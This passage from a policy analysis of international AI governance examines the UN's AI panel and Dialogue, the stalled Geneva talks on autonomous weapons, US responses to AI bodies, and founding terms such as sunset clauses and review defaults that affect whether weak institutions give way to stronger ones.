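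The EJIL: Talk! article, by three legal scholars, found little common ground in the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted human rights law as the basis for AI governance. Turkey, Japan and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. According to the article, access to AI technology, which many delegations raised, had the best chance of producing actual commitments.

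In an 18-page summary published in September, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and that the UN offered a distinctive platform for the work. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) agrees about the platform but warns that universal membership makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Smaller groups can move faster. France, Spain and UNICEF, for example, formed a coalition on child safety at a recent dialogue without waiting for everyone else to agree.

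Stokel-Walker asked Oweke in September whether the company leaders' calls for slower development would change anything at the UN. Oweke thought this unlikely in the short run, because the UN had already settled its arrangements for AI and the only time to review the panel and the Dialogue, and "potentially give it more teeth", would be 2027 or 2028. This is the closest the AI record comes to lock-in, because an experienced negotiator expected the existing timetable to hold back stronger action even as demand for it rose.

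But the timetable does not bind governments tightly. Oweke added that any member state can introduce a new General Assembly resolution at any time, as the United States and China have both done on AI. If nobody proposes stronger powers before the review, the reason is more likely to be that governments expect too little support, especially from Washington, than that the timetable stopped them. Oweke called persuading the American government to invest in the UN's role "an extremely uphill task".

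### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, are a better test because many governments have asked for a binding treaty and others have refused. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and a formal group of experts has met since 2017. The convention binds its parties, but the expert group can only discuss and recommend, and it works by consensus.

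In 2023 the parties asked the group to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's work was due to end with the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states favoured binding rules by the middle of the conference. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

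The parties still could not agree to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week:

- Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening "consider and formulate", the phrase from the old mandate, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
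- On Friday the chair's text turned the protocol into a "framework protocol", and later drafts reduced it to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

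Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which wants a treaty, and some details come from a closed meeting. But Jurist also reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), Israel also opposed binding rules. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer urged compromise before the final text emerged, saying, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

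Governments and humanitarian groups disagree about how much the compromise achieved. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss have a point, since the group previously had to list elements of an instrument and can now write one. But by the end of 2028 governments will have discussed the subject in Geneva for fourteen years, and any party will still be able to block a binding text.

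The consensus rule made a large difference here. If all 98 states belong to the convention, they make up about 77 per cent of its parties, and a two-thirds vote would have needed only 86. Opponents also removed the words that pointed to a treaty, as they had in the forest talks, which is one of the signs of a decoy. The innocent explanation is harder to believe than it was for forests, because the United States and Russia openly oppose binding rules.

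Officials have also used the CCW to argue against a rival process. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and held consultations in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records similar support for another Assembly resolution. The Assembly can decide by majority, so no single state could stop it from opening treaty negotiations. Russia has repeatedly called the CCW group the best forum for the subject, and India argued in 2023 that the Assembly would be duplicating its work. As the refusal claim predicts, both governments cited a body in which they have a veto against one in which they do not. However, neither government was wavering, and both would probably have opposed a binding treaty in any forum.

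An existing body has not always kept states from negotiating elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on landmine rules that many governments thought too weak. Canada invited those governments to Ottawa that October, and they adopted a complete ban less than a year later. When the CCW failed to open negotiations on a cluster bomb treaty in 2006, Norway started a separate process that produced a ban in 2008. Both treaties are stronger than anything the CCW produced on those weapons. The third premise of the entrenchment claim, that a stronger successor must come through the existing body or replace it, was false in both cases.

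The CCW even helped the landmine ban a little. Governments that favoured a ban first met alongside its sessions in Geneva, and they learned from its failures that they would have to act without the others. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons would have more to build on if they also negotiated outside the CCW, because its expert group has spent several years writing a draft text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from that draft.

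But the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out three of the countries best able to build such weapons, though it might put pressure on them and their suppliers. The new mandate could delay even that treaty, because a government that would have joined a separate process in 2027 can now justify waiting for the experts to finish in 2028. Løvold told Reuters during the conference that the draft deal seemed designed to keep the talks trapped "for years to come". Any loss from the delay depends on how many governments were ready to leave the existing talks, and so far none has announced a separate process.

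### What Washington accepted and refused

The United States has welcomed weak international AI bodies much less consistently than one would expect if such bodies mainly helped reluctant governments refuse strong ones.

| Date | Administration | Proposal | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | International study panel on AI | Opposed |
| June 2020 | Trump | Global Partnership on AI | Joined |
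| November 2023 | Biden | Bletchley declaration, non-binding | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | Biden | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for |
| September 2024 | Biden | Council of Europe convention, binding but loose | Signed, not ratified |
| February 2025 | Trump | Paris statement, non-binding | Declined |
| August 2025 | Trump | Resolution creating the UN panel and Dialogue | Did not block consensus |
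| December 2025 | Trump | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Trump | Appointment of the UN panel's members | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Trump | New Delhi declaration, non-binding | Endorsed |
| November 2026 | Trump | Mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed, then accepted a weaker one |

According to Nawar, the United States rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to international constraints, and accepted the New Delhi declaration because it involved only voluntary coordination. American statements partly support this explanation. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Kratsios, who had brought the country into GPAI five years earlier, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected "centralized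 control and global governance" of AI.

But the Paris statement was voluntary too, so fear of binding rules cannot be the whole explanation. The Paris statement cited the Global Digital Compact, in which governments had promised to create the UN panel and the Dialogue, while the New Delhi declaration mentions neither body. The Paris text also gave more space to sustainability and inclusion, which the Trump administration disliked in other settings. Washington also had separate reasons to want good relations with India in 2026. Nobody outside the administration can say which of these mattered most.

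The American vote against the panel's members is hard to reconcile with the refusal claim. A panel that may not prescribe policy gives a government about as good an excuse as it could want for avoiding an AI inspectorate. American officials may have rejected this excuse because they could refuse openly with few consequences and so did not need it. If so, the refusal claim's second premise, that states face serious consequences for refusing, does not apply to the United States, whose refusal matters most.

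Alternatively, they may have taken the groundwork claim seriously and opposed the panel because they expected it to grow. Lovelace's complaint that the UN had no business dictating AI governance makes more sense as a warning about the future than as a description of the panel. But the same administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has written reports for nearly four decades without acquiring any power over governments, so general hostility to UN bodies may be enough to explain the opposition.

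The change of US administration had a more visible effect on American policy than any of the AI bodies did. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against one in 2025, while the talks in Geneva continued under the same consensus rule. It opposed a binding treaty on these weapons under both administrations. The Biden administration, too, preferred voluntary rules, and it promoted a non-binding political declaration on military AI. American reluctance to accept binding limits on its weapons therefore predates most of the institutions that might have caused it.

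China's record is less informative. China endorsed the texts from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, voted for the UN panel's members, and in July 2025 proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these steps required it to let inspectors into a laboratory. Its support for weak bodies could be a step towards accepting a strong one, or a way of looking cooperative while giving up little. Its officials have not had to show which, because there has been no AI inspectorate for them to accept or reject.

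## Comparing a weak start with waiting, and the founding terms that change the result

A critic and a defender of the UN's AI panel can agree on everything it has done and still disagree about whether governments should have founded it. They may be comparing it with different alternatives, such as an inspectorate, a smaller club of countries, another weak body or nothing.

### A simple comparison

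Let *B* be the benefit of the weak body in the interim, after its costs, and *S* the value of a strong one. Let *p* be the chance of getting the strong one after a weak start, and *q* the chance without a weak start (the earlier *p*₁ and *p*₀). A weak start is worth *B* + *pS* and waiting is worth *qS*, so the weak start is better when

*B* + *pS* > *qS*, which is the same as *B*/*S* > *q* − *p*.

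For example, if the weak body is worth 5 per cent as much as the strong one, founding it is better than waiting as long as doing so lowers the chance of the strong one by less than five percentage points.

| | *B* | *S* | *p* | *q* | Weak start | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimates | 5 | 100 | 10% | 20% | 15 | 20 |
| Defender's estimates | 5 | 100 | 10% | 4% | 15 | 4 |

These two people disagree only about *q*.

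A weak body can't lower the chance of a strong one by more than *q*, because the chance can't fall below zero. Someone who puts *q* at 2 per cent should therefore welcome any weak body worth more than 2 per cent of *S*, even one that would rule out a treaty completely. So crowding out should worry people more if they think a treaty is likely. The loss can be small. For example, on the lower of the earlier estimates, the forest forum removed at most a 14 per cent chance of treaty talks. If talks had a one in five chance of producing a treaty, the forum lowered the chance of a treaty by less than three percentage points.

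A very large *S* has the opposite effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival, has drafted an agreement to prevent its development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that signatories would ban the development of superintelligence, and that if other methods failed, states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing it. If such an agreement prevented human extinction, *S* could easily be a thousand times *B*, and a weak start would be a mistake if it lowered the chance of the agreement by even a fifth of a percentage point. For people who share MIRI's view of the danger, whether *p* is higher or lower than *q* matters far more than the panel's reports themselves.

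### Adding delay

A weak start that raises the chance of a strong body is always better than waiting, provided it doesn't delay the strong body and *B* isn't negative. If it does cause a delay, waiting can be better. Suppose the important decisions about AI fall within the next ten years, a strong body is worth 10 units for each of those years in which it operates, and a weak one is worth 1 unit a year until a strong one replaces it.

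| Strategy | Chance of a strong body | Opens after | Expected ten-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 25% | 4 years | 15.0 |
| Weak start | 40% | 7 years | 20.8 |
| Weak start, slower | 40% | 9 years | 13.6 |
| Weak start, no better odds but faster | 25% | 3 years | 25.8 |

The second row, for example, has a 40 per cent chance of 7 + 30 = 37 units and a 60 per cent chance of 10, for an expected value of 20.8. If the strong body takes two years longer, the weak start becomes worse than waiting, although it still makes a strong body much more likely. The last row is roughly what defenders think happened with ozone, where the convention may have saved a year or two.

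### Preparing for a crisis instead

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks *p* and *q* are both close to zero until powerful AI does visible damage. *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, his paper, argues that the United States can regulate AI at home and wants little from other countries on AI regulation. The United States and China both treat their best models as strategic secrets, which makes inspection politically very difficult. Other governments have little leverage and often know little about AI.

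Even if governments agreed on something now, Leicht expects later events to overtake it. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright might end up being about weapons. As the subject became more important, ministers would take over from technical officials and would have little reason to honour compromises others had made for different purposes. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed when AI became a political issue. If Leicht is right, a weak body's groundwork soon loses its value.

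Leicht therefore advises people to write narrow proposals in advance and keep them "in the drawer". Each should address one problem, use the language of the officials who would handle it, and allow leaders to adopt part of it at a late-night crisis meeting. This would raise *q* with little effort and without founding an institution. Leicht's models are the naval treaty of 1922, signed once the arms race had become too expensive for Britain, and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

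Both examples support waiting less than they seem to. Japan left the naval treaty in 1936, and Leicht concedes that the Iran deal did not last either. The Iran deal also relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had worked in the country for years, so the negotiators didn't have to build an inspectorate. The AI Act became law in 2024 with much of its original structure, which suggests that early work can survive a change of political priorities.

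In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) agree that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, but they give existing institutions a larger role. They want governments to settle a treaty's main obligations, definitions and compliance arrangements beforehand, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and to rely on existing enforcement bodies. They also want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to have formal powers to respond to a crisis, and they suggest that governments could explore draft texts informally at the UN's Global Dialogue.

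The precedent cited for having a text ready in advance is the 2016 amendment restricting hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments agreed to it. That supports drafting early, but governments were amending the Montreal Protocol, a strong treaty with its own secretariat and fund, and no sudden crisis prompted them to do so.

Wilkinson and colleagues' case studies give more mixed evidence on whether having an existing institution helps. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, Britain's new cyber security centre coordinated the domestic response, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The World Health Organization was well established before COVID-19, yet governments mostly responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this partly on its lack of enforcement powers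 and partly on disputes about the origin of the disease and whom to trust. An AI forum without such powers could fail in the same way, especially if the United States and China blamed each other for an AI accident.

Leicht's plan is compatible with a weak start, since a weak body's staff could write the drafts. Unlike a think tank, though, the staff would need permission from member governments.

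### Treaty campaigners against soft texts

The clearest opposition to interim soft law comes from campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023 the United States announced a voluntary political declaration on military AI. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) objected that it was weaker than a written proposal the United States had already made with five allies. In that proposal, the United States had recognised that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and the declaration did neither. The announcement came a week before a conference in Costa Rica where Latin American and Caribbean governments were expected to call for treaty negotiations.

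Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’* (2023) quotes the campaign calling the declaration "toxic" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2019) raised a similar suspicion about the talks in Geneva, telling delegates of growing concern that military powers were using them to "placate civil society, distract public attention, and manage media expectations". Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) welcomed the draft text from the talks but called it a basis for negotiations, "not an end in itself".

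In the model's terms, the campaigners thought *q* was fairly high, because by their count more than 80 states already wanted negotiations, and that *B* was close to zero. They were right to worry about going backwards, since a soft text can lower the starting point for the next negotiation. But there is little sign that the declaration reduced support for a treaty. More than fifty countries endorsed it, and by November 2026 the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. That count may not use the same definition as the earlier figure of more than 80, and support might have grown faster without the declaration.

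Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence are usually less hostile to weak bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, reports that many researchers consider existing efforts insufficient, a much weaker criticism than calling them harmful. In *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, David Manheim also supports narrower rules on AI, as long as they don't further delay action on catastrophic risks.

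Manheim worries mainly that waiting lowers *q*. He grants that early negotiators may lock in bad details, but thinks governments that wait until they urgently need a treaty will have no time to work out the details. He cites the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement as a warning. Governments proposed a binding treaty in 2021 without a common view of its purpose. They held formal treaty negotiations from the start, but in Manheim's judgement the resulting agreement contains no real commitments.

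### Expiry dates

Founders can also try to change *p* through a weak body's founding terms. An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, ends the body unless its members renew it, which should make a useless body easier to replace.

Expiry dates are common in treaties. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, most of which have a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports fixed terms in just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. States often follow one fixed-term agreement with another.

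The 1962 coffee agreement shows why states might want a fixed term. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing production wanted room to expand. A fixed term let both sides sign, and members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. This is close to what supporters of a weak start hope for, although the agreement had binding quotas from the beginning.

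Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, finds that states use fixed terms more when they are averse to risk and unsure how an agreement will turn out, and less when renegotiating is difficult. AI governance seems an obvious candidate for fixed terms, but Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, identifies a complication she calls noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If AI accidents increase because companies release more capable models, governments will struggle to judge at the renewal date whether their forum has helped. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions and laws also significantly influence how long states make an agreement last. The prevalence of fixed terms elsewhere may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would suit an AI body.

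If the weak body has an expiry date, a member that wants a stronger one can threaten not to renew it. Others will believe the threat only if that member would rather have no body than the weak one, which in the model means that *B* is smaller than (*q* − *p*)*S*. A sunset clause therefore gives supporters of a strong body the most leverage when they think the weak one does more harm than good, because others know they will renew a body they find useful.

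The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members this kind of leverage because it had an initial term of 25 years, after which they had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, as part of a package that also strengthened the review process and called for a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Governments adopted the ban that year, although negotiations had begun before the extension conference. Once the treaty was permanent, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer use its expiry date as leverage.

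The Internet Governance Forum is a less encouraging example, and it resembles the AI bodies more closely. The UN founded it in 2005 to discuss internet policy, and Cihon and colleagues note that it has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the forum's mandate had a time limit, but that governments renewed it in 2010 and 2015. Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that they made it "a permanent forum of the United Nations" in December 2025. Three deadlines passed without the forum gaining power over governments or closing. Many of its members presumably found it useful, so this need not be lock-in, but the deadlines didn't force governments to choose between strengthening the forum and ending it.

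The UN secretariat's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) reports that more than 85 per cent of active mandates have no instructions for review or termination, and that "inertia" can make renewal the default even where such instructions exist. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have repeated over 80 per cent of the previous text.

On 31 March 2026 the Assembly voted 168 to 4 to adopt a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates (Global Issues, *UN80*, 2026). The resolution commits members to including review clauses in new mandates and, "as appropriate", retirement clauses (text on Dodds's blog, *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*, 2026).

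Sunset clauses can also end useful work. ISHR (2026), which supports human rights defenders, opposed standard expiry dates for human rights mandates in a submission with other groups, and asked the UN to give most weight to the people those mandates protect. An AI panel could likewise lose its mandate if it came up for renewal when powerful governments disliked its findings.

### Reviews and their defaults

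A review matters more if members' failure to agree triggers a change. Normally the body continues unchanged, which favors those who want it weak. Founders could instead provide that the body closes, or that negotiations on stronger powers open unless a majority votes to stop them.

The UN Security Council used a reversed default of this kind in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China therefore could not use a veto to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that a default can bypass a veto but can't make the losing side comply.

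The draft resolution that the UN (2025) issued that July contained nothing as strong for the UN's AI bodies. Under its last paragraph, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference during a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The paragraph doesn't cover the case where the Assembly makes no decision.

### Rules that members can change by vote

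The Montreal Protocol addresses the risk of early rules becoming fixed more directly. Its members can use a procedure called *adjustment* to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already lists. They must seek consensus first, but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The new limit then binds every member without ratification by national parliaments. In 1990 members replaced the original 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

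Members made these changes by consensus, so the option of voting may have mattered mainly as a threat. They were also learning that the ozone layer was in worse condition, and substitutes were cheaper, than they had thought. The procedure spared them a new round of ratification each time, though it did not create the will to act. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which is why adding hydrofluorocarbons took so much longer.

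The procedure would suit an agreement in which governments report training runs above a certain amount of computing power, because members could change the threshold as the technology changed. It would not help a body that only writes reports, which has no limits to adjust. The original protocol also required the majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the listed chemicals. A similar rule based on computing capacity might reassure the United States, but it would also come close to giving that country a veto.

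Modular protocols let governments add obligations one subject at a time. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a framework convention on AI with a wide scope and specific obligations on the subjects where states already converge. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to split the regulation of military AI into separate treaties on matters such as testing standards and liability, so that powerful states could ratify only some of them.

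The air pollution convention gained eight protocols between 1984 and 1999, and governments could stay out of any they disliked, as Britain did with the first sulphur cut. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is also modular and has added two protocols since 1980, but in November its members couldn't agree to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. Modular agreements help when reluctant governments are content to stay out, but under consensus rules those governments can also stop everyone else from starting negotiations.

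### Staff, data and a clause about treaties

Founders can make a weak body easier to replace by arranging for a successor to take over its staff, data and equipment. States did this for chemical weapons through a preparatory commission, which began work in 1993, trained inspectors and wrote procedures, then handed everything to the permanent inspectorate in 1997. However, governments had already signed the treaty, so the commission knew what it was preparing for. The equivalent commission for the comprehensive nuclear test ban has built a worldwide monitoring network and operated it for decades, although the treaty has not entered into force.

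In 1999, the G7 countries founded the Financial Stability Forum, without a treaty, as a place for officials to discuss risks to the financial system. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board, again without a treaty, giving it more members, a broader mandate and peer reviews while keeping its base in Basel. The crisis and the existing forum together led to a quick upgrade. But the Board still can't bind its members, so even this successful upgrade fell short of creating a stronger successor.

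An AI company might show a study panel confidential test results because the panel can't punish anyone, but it will probably share less if the panel's rules let a future inspectorate inherit those results. Founders could limit transfers to testing methods, definitions and anonymized data, which would still save a successor much of the work.

The easiest term to include is a clause stating that the weak body doesn't rule out a later treaty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was "without prejudice to the conclusion of a Treaty" banning all tests, but that treaty took another 33 years to conclude. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and obliged its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. They concluded a chemical weapons treaty two decades later, after the Cold War had ended.

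Neither clause gave unwilling governments a reason to agree. A non-preclusion clause would at least make it harder to argue that a subject belongs in only one forum, as Russia has argued about autonomous weapons and the CCW.

### Why reluctant governments resist these terms

A government that wants a weak body to stay weak will object most to the founding terms that are most likely to strengthen it. Suppose such a government gains 3 units from a weak body, would lose 20 from a strong one, and expects no strong one if it blocks the weak one. If the weak body has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a strong one, joining is worth 3 − (0.05 × 20) = 2 units. If better founding terms raise that chance to 20 per cent, joining is worth 3 − (0.20 × 20) = −1 unit, and the government refuses. In this example, founders can't raise the chance above 15 per cent without offering the government something else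 in return.

The terms of the UN's AI resolution changed during negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), negotiators explicitly limited the scope to non-military AI in June 2025. That draft also included a request for consultations on a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the July draft moved these follow-up negotiations into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue now have the vaguer task of seeking "common understandings". The drafts don't show who asked for each change, and some governments may have wanted fewer meetings.

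Reluctant governments will resist some terms more than others. They may welcome an expiry date because it gives them a chance to close the body, while its supporters hope to use the same date to strengthen it. Majority voting offers reluctant governments no such advantage. If Koremenos is right that uncertain states want expiry dates as insurance, founders will find it easier to secure one early, before governments know whether stronger rules would help or hurt them.

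### The Oxford Martin plan for the summits

The most detailed proposals for reforming an existing AI forum concern the summit series. In a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco and colleagues recommended splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the most advanced AI and include countries with strong AI industries or relevant regulation, perhaps with leading companies as observers. Track 2 would cover AI's public benefits and be open to many more countries. A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, and three successive hosts would coordinate their agendas around a multi-year plan. Officials would also meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

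These changes would probably raise *B*, because separate tracks would keep other topics from crowding out discussion of dangerous models, as happened in New Delhi, and someone would be responsible for checking companies' promises. They might also raise *p*, because the core team would build knowledge that a later institution could use. Velasco and colleagues list sixteen possible members for Track 1, including the United States, China and the EU. That group could negotiate more easily than the 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and it would include the governments whose consent matters most.

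The plan adds little risk of entrenchment, because it is explicitly meant to avoid the kind of large bureaucracy that was associated with institutions' survival in Debre and Dijkstra's data. But none of the memo's six recommendations sets an expiry date, a default if members disagree, or a route to binding rules. If governments adopted all six, the summits would improve but remain a weak institution, and there would be no particular reason for them to become stronger.

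Velasco and colleagues might answer that more demanding terms would drive governments away. They write that keeping political support is the main difficulty, and that leaders have taken part because each host could shape the event to suit itself. In their July 2026 update, they were still asking for the two tracks and a more durable secretariat. Governments have been more willing to plan the hosting of summits. According to Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the next summit is in Geneva in 2027, which fits the memo's preference for neutral venues.

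The memo also recommends that the summits work closely with the international network of AI safety institutes, which Wilkinson and colleagues would like to use in a crisis. In January 2025 the network had members from nine countries and the EU, but not from China. The memo warns that relying too heavily on the network could discourage Chinese participation. Giving these institutes more authority would provide expertise quickly, but might make it harder to reach an agreement that includes both leading AI powers.

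As a modest addition, the core team could keep draft agreements up to date, such as one on how to report serious AI accidents. Governments would not have to endorse the drafts in advance, so a reluctant host would have less reason to object, although it could still refuse to pay for the team.
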